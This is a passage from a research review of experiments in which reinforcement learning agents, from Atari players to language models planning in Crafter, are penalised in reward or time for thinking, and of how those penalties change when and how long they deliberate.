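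Compute DQN made an average of 3.6 decisions per second, compared with a fixed 12 for the ordinary agent, and scored higher in 75% of 46 games. The penalty on computation may explain little of this improvement. Both agents trained for 40 million decisions, so Compute DQN saw over three times as much play, and repeating actions can also help an agent explore. Orenstein and colleagues doubt that the extra play explains the higher scores, because scores generally didn't improve most in the games where Compute DQN saved the most computation.

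They then varied the penalty in three games, from a tenth of the standard value to ten times as much. The agents decided less often as the penalty rose, and approached 12 decisions per second as the penalty neared zero. In Pong, even agents that rarely made decisions played well. In Breakout and Asterix, high penalties lowered the score.

The agents also varied how often they made decisions within a game. In Pong, the agent made more decisions as the ball approached its paddle and fewer after hitting the ball. In Breakout, it decided more often as the ball sped up and less often when the ball was bouncing behind the wall of blocks.

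Breakout also shows that a penalty on computation can reduce it before the agent has learned to benefit from it. The decision rate halved within the first million decisions, when the agent still played badly and additional decisions added little to its score. The rate rose again as the agent learned to use additional decisions to score points.

### A price on planning

The agents that Labiosa and Hanna trained to choose between a fast policy and a planner come closer to deliberation, because planning delays reaching the goal. Planning is worthwhile only if the fast policy would need more than 1 + α times as many moves as the plan, where α is the ratio of the penalty for planning one move ahead to the penalty for making a move. At the standard α of 0.5, the threshold is 1.5 times as many moves.

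When α rose and the agents planned less, they sometimes relied on the fast policy even in layouts where it wasted moves. The mix of short, medium and long plans stayed roughly constant. Labiosa and Hanna conclude that the agents learned when to plan but not how far ahead to plan.

In one of their environments, a simplified Sokoban with three boxes, the agent's average return was −24.3, compared with −133.0 for always using the fast policy and −44.7 for the best fixed length of plan. To do this well, the agent needed to know when the fast policy was unreliable. The designers therefore gave it a measure of the uncertainty in that policy's output, which averages the predictions of four networks. Without this measure, the agent's return fell to −73.9. The agent has no hidden state, but it receives its four most recent observations. When it received only the current one, its return fell to −110.7.

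*Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025) studied an agent that explores a tree of possible futures before each real move. At every step, a small network either explores further or ends the search and makes a move. The tree stores the results, so the network can build on its earlier computation without a hidden state.

The agent fills a knapsack with a weight limit of 20, choosing from nine items. It earns up to 1 for the value of the items it packs, and two versions of the task add a bonus of 1 or 2 for an optimal selection. The agent receives a penalty on each step, whether it searches or packs an item, so this is a per-step cost like the one in Sokoban. The table shows the average length of its search before a move.

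| Cost per step | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00025 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 19.5 |
| 0.0005 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 9.8 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 14.0 |
| 0.0015 | 3.2 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| 0.002 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 8.8 |

Without a bonus, the agent searched less each time the cost rose. With a bonus of 1, it searched for about seven steps at nearly every cost and cut back to 3.8 only when the cost reached 0.008. With a bonus of 2, it tended to search less as the cost rose, but the decline was uneven, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

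At every cost in the table, the agent searched more when the bonus was larger. In Sokoban, raising the step cost increases both the penalty for pausing and the benefit of solving a level. Wang varied the two separately, and they had opposite effects. In the knapsack task, a per-step cost can do little to encourage thinking. The episode ends when nothing more fits, so a poor selection doesn't lead to a long failure in which step penalties accumulate.

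The agent didn't always find the best amount of search. At a cost of 0.008 and a bonus of 1, its return was 1.212, while a version fixed at nine search steps returned 1.600 net of the same cost, so the agent had evidently learned to search too little. A likely reason is that search helps little early in training, so the agent learned to avoid the cost before it learned to use the results. The fixed-length version had to keep searching, so it could learn to benefit from it.

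With no cost and a bonus of 2, the agent made the opposite mistake and searched too long. It took 19.8 steps and earned a return of 2.672. At a cost of 0.0005, it searched half as long and earned 2.789, even after the deductions. The small cost may have helped it learn, perhaps because shorter searches make it easier to connect a choice with its outcome.

### When the world doesn't wait

In the studies so far, designers deduct the cost of thinking from the reward. Two papers from 2026 make agents pay in time instead.

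In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave a simple agent tasks that vary in difficulty and urgency. For each task, the agent picks one of five thinking modes, and the slower modes are more accurate. The agent is a lookup table of learned values, with no neural network or recurrence. Li and colleagues trained one copy in a version of the environment where thinking takes no time and another in a version where it does, then tested both in the second version.

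| Result with the clock running | Trained without the clock | Trained with the clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the slowest mode | 93.6% | 21.2% |
| Missed the deadline | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Succeeded | 16.1% | 46.7% |
| Average return | −1.03 | +0.80 |

The first agent had learned a sensible policy for the wrong conditions. If thinking improves accuracy and carries no penalty, the slowest mode is always best. The agent lost reward because it finished only 21% of its tasks in time, though it succeeded on about 77% of those.

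When tasks follow one another, running late on one leaves less time for the next. In a chain of tasks with fixed deadlines, the agent trained without the clock missed 88.9% of the deadlines, while the agent trained with it missed 3.7% and used the slower modes mainly for tasks with time to spare.

Unlike a per-step penalty, a deadline on a single task doesn't penalize thinking until the deadline passes. In *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues instead study games in which all time spent thinking has consequences. Their agent has a planner that searches possible futures and a small network, the gate, that sets how long the planner runs. They train the planner first, then keep it fixed while the gate learns from reward.

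In Pac-Man, Snake and a real-time version of Tetris, the agent works as follows:

1. The gate picks a budget of one to four frames of the game.
2. The planner searches for that long, with 32 simulated futures per frame.
3. Meanwhile a fast policy, which is the planner's own network without the search, supplies a move for every frame but the last.
4. On the last frame, the agent makes the move that the planner chose.

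The planner runs 32 simulations per frame regardless of the budget, so a short budget saves no computation. The only drawback of a longer search is that the agent acts on the fast policy's moves while it waits.

The researchers also trained gates for Speed Hex and Speed Go, board games where the position stays fixed during a search but the player's clock runs down. When the clock runs out, the fast policy takes over. The gate in these two games is recurrent, and its hidden state can track the game and the time remaining.

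| Game | Best fixed budget | Learned budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pac-Man, score | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris, score | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake, score | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex, expected result | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go, expected result | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The learned budget performed best in all five games. In the board games, it also beat hand-designed rules, such as spending most of the time in the middle of the game. Choosing budgets at random did worse than any fixed budget, so varying the budget helps only if the agent varies it in the right places.

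In Tetris, the gate chose single-frame budgets almost only when the board was nearly empty, and longer ones when it was crowded. In Pac-Man, it chose the shortest budget when a ghost was close and the longest when ghosts were far away. A close ghost probably makes a good move more valuable, but it also makes delay more dangerous, and the second effect seems to have been larger. This pattern is consistent with agents deliberating mainly when they have time.

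The board games provide the clearest test of how one trained network responds to scarce computation. The gate mostly chose the shortest search when the clock allowed 300 simulations, and chose longer searches much more often when it allowed 4,100. The same network was used in both conditions without retraining, so the difference can't be a side effect of training with a different penalty on computation.

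### Planning in words

Researchers can penalize language models for thinking based on the number of tokens, or fragments of text, they generate. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, trained the model Llama-3.1-8B to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, from text descriptions. Before any action, the model can write a plan, which stays in its input until it writes another. The model rereads the plan and up to 16 recent observations instead of carrying a recurrent hidden state. The game pauses while the model writes, and the researchers do not discount future rewards, so planning does not directly reduce the model's reward unless they add a penalty.

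The model first learned to imitate 1,024 games played by a larger model that planned every 2 to 12 steps, then trained with reinforcement learning. After both stages, it scored 0.387, compared with 0.298 for an agent trained the same way without plans.

Without the imitation stage, an agent that could plan scored lower (0.210) than one that could not (0.274). The planning agent also wrote six times as many tokens as the one that had learned by imitation. Letting the agent think freely and rewarding good play were not enough to produce useful plans here. This agrees with Hanna and Corrado's hypothesis that useful thoughts often come from earlier training.

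Paglieri and colleagues penalized each token of a plan by 0, 0.001 or 0.005. At the highest rate, a 100-token plan incurred a penalty of 0.5. The penalties made the agent plan less often and write shorter plans, and the higher penalty had the larger effect. The agent's score stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that a well-trained agent does much of its planning without writing it down. It is also possible that written plans help mainly during training. Forbidding a trained, unpenalized agent to write plans would show how much it still relied on them.

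The agent planned less as training went on even without a token penalty, so the penalty only strengthened an existing trend. Planning can itself hurt performance, because an agent that constantly replans may keep changing course. A larger model without extra training scored 0.379 when it planned every four steps, 0.349 when it planned at every step, and 0.343 when it never planned.

In early experiments, Paglieri and colleagues penalized frequent planning, long responses and invalid actions. The agents often stopped planning, so the researchers removed these penalties from their main runs. The knapsack agent's results at the highest penalty look similar. In both cases, the agent could avoid the penalty by thinking less, which is easier to learn than thinking well.

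Li and colleagues obtained a more flexible response by telling a model how many tokens it could use. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with budgets between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, and rewarded only correct answers that stayed within the budget. The trained model used 421 tokens on average with the smallest budget and 1,409 with the largest. A model trained with the same maximum length, but rewarded only for correctness, used 1,892 and 2,413 respectively. With the smallest budget, the first model used almost four fifths fewer tokens than the second, and its accuracy was about two percentage points lower (76.5% compared with 78.6%).

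### Less thinking, and sometimes better timing

| Agent | Recurrent? | What has a price | Effect of a higher price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari agent with options | No | Switching options | Switches less often |
| Compute DQN | No | Each decision | Decides less often |
| Agent with a fast policy and a planner | No, but receives four observations | Each move planned ahead | Plans less often, with the same mix of lengths |
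| Dynamic Thinker | Its search tree serves as memory | Every step | Searches less, unless the prize is large enough |
| Agent with five thinking modes | No | Time before a deadline | Uses the slowest mode less |
| Gate for a planner | Yes, in the board games | Game frames or clock time | Searches more briefly on a short clock |
| Language model in Crafter | No, but rereads its history | Tokens in a plan | Writes fewer and shorter plans |

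The direction is consistent. Apart from some noise in the knapsack results, a higher price led to less deliberation or left it unchanged.

It is less clear whether a larger penalty also makes deliberation more selective. Some penalty seems necessary, since an agent that loses nothing by thinking has no reason to be selective about when it thinks. For example, the agent trained without a clock chose the slowest mode almost every time. Compute DQN and the gate, which were penalized for thinking, learned to think more at some moments than at others.

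Beyond that point, raising the penalty may only reduce the total amount of thinking. Labiosa and Hanna's agents cut back on both short and long plans. For Compute DQN and the Crafter agent, the published comparisons across penalties report averages. These could fall in the same way whether the agent dropped its least useful thinking or thinking at random. Measuring how much of the thinking at each penalty comes before choices the agent would otherwise get wrong could distinguish the two cases.

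No study found that penalizing computation or delay causes agents to deliberate. Agents generally thought most often when thinking carried little or no penalty, and the maze agent learned to plan without any explicit penalty. A small penalty improved the knapsack agent's return while reducing its search.

These results don't rule out the opposite effect in Sokoban, because most of these experiments increase the penalty for thinking without changing the penalty for acting. A penalty on every step applies to both, and can encourage a thinking step that saves more than one later step. Dynamic Thinker receives such a penalty, but the knapsack task has few steps to save.

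In Labiosa and Hanna's task, returns consist only of costs, so doubling the costs of planning and acting together would double every return and leave the best policy unchanged. In such a task, a cost on every step gives the agent a reason to plan, but the size of that cost doesn't affect how much planning is best. None of these seven studies raises the cost of acting while holding the cost of thinking fixed, which would be necessary to test whether a cost can encourage deliberation.

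### From built-in planners to a recurrent network

The general direction probably carries over to a network like the DRC, which also learns by making actions that lead to more reward more likely. Raising the penalty only for waiting should therefore make it wait less. The closest equivalent is the experiment that lowered the penalty for no-ops, in which the networks used more no-ops as the penalty fell, although their total stalling hardly changed.

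The size of the effect is much harder to transfer to the DRC. A built-in planner gives useful results from the start of training or soon after, and the agent only has to learn when to call it. In Muppidi and colleagues' study the planner is fixed, so penalizing its use can't affect how well it works. The DRC has to learn the computation itself, and a per-step cost could change that computation as well as how often the network pauses to use it.

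Agents with built-in planners also receive information that a recurrent policy would have to compute itself. Labiosa and Hanna's agent receives an uncertainty score, and the gate receives the planner's estimate of how well the game is going. Even the recurrent gate relies on a separate planner for search, so its response to limited time doesn't show that a recurrent policy can deliberate in its hidden state.

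A per-step penalty might be especially harmful to a recurrent network, because the network's extra computation is useless at first and an early penalty could eliminate pauses before they begin to help. This seems to have happened to some of the agents in Crafter and the knapsack task. The DRC avoids part of this problem because it can learn to improve a plan during moves that it has to make anyway. Its extra computation may therefore already be useful enough to justify a pause by the time pauses are penalized.
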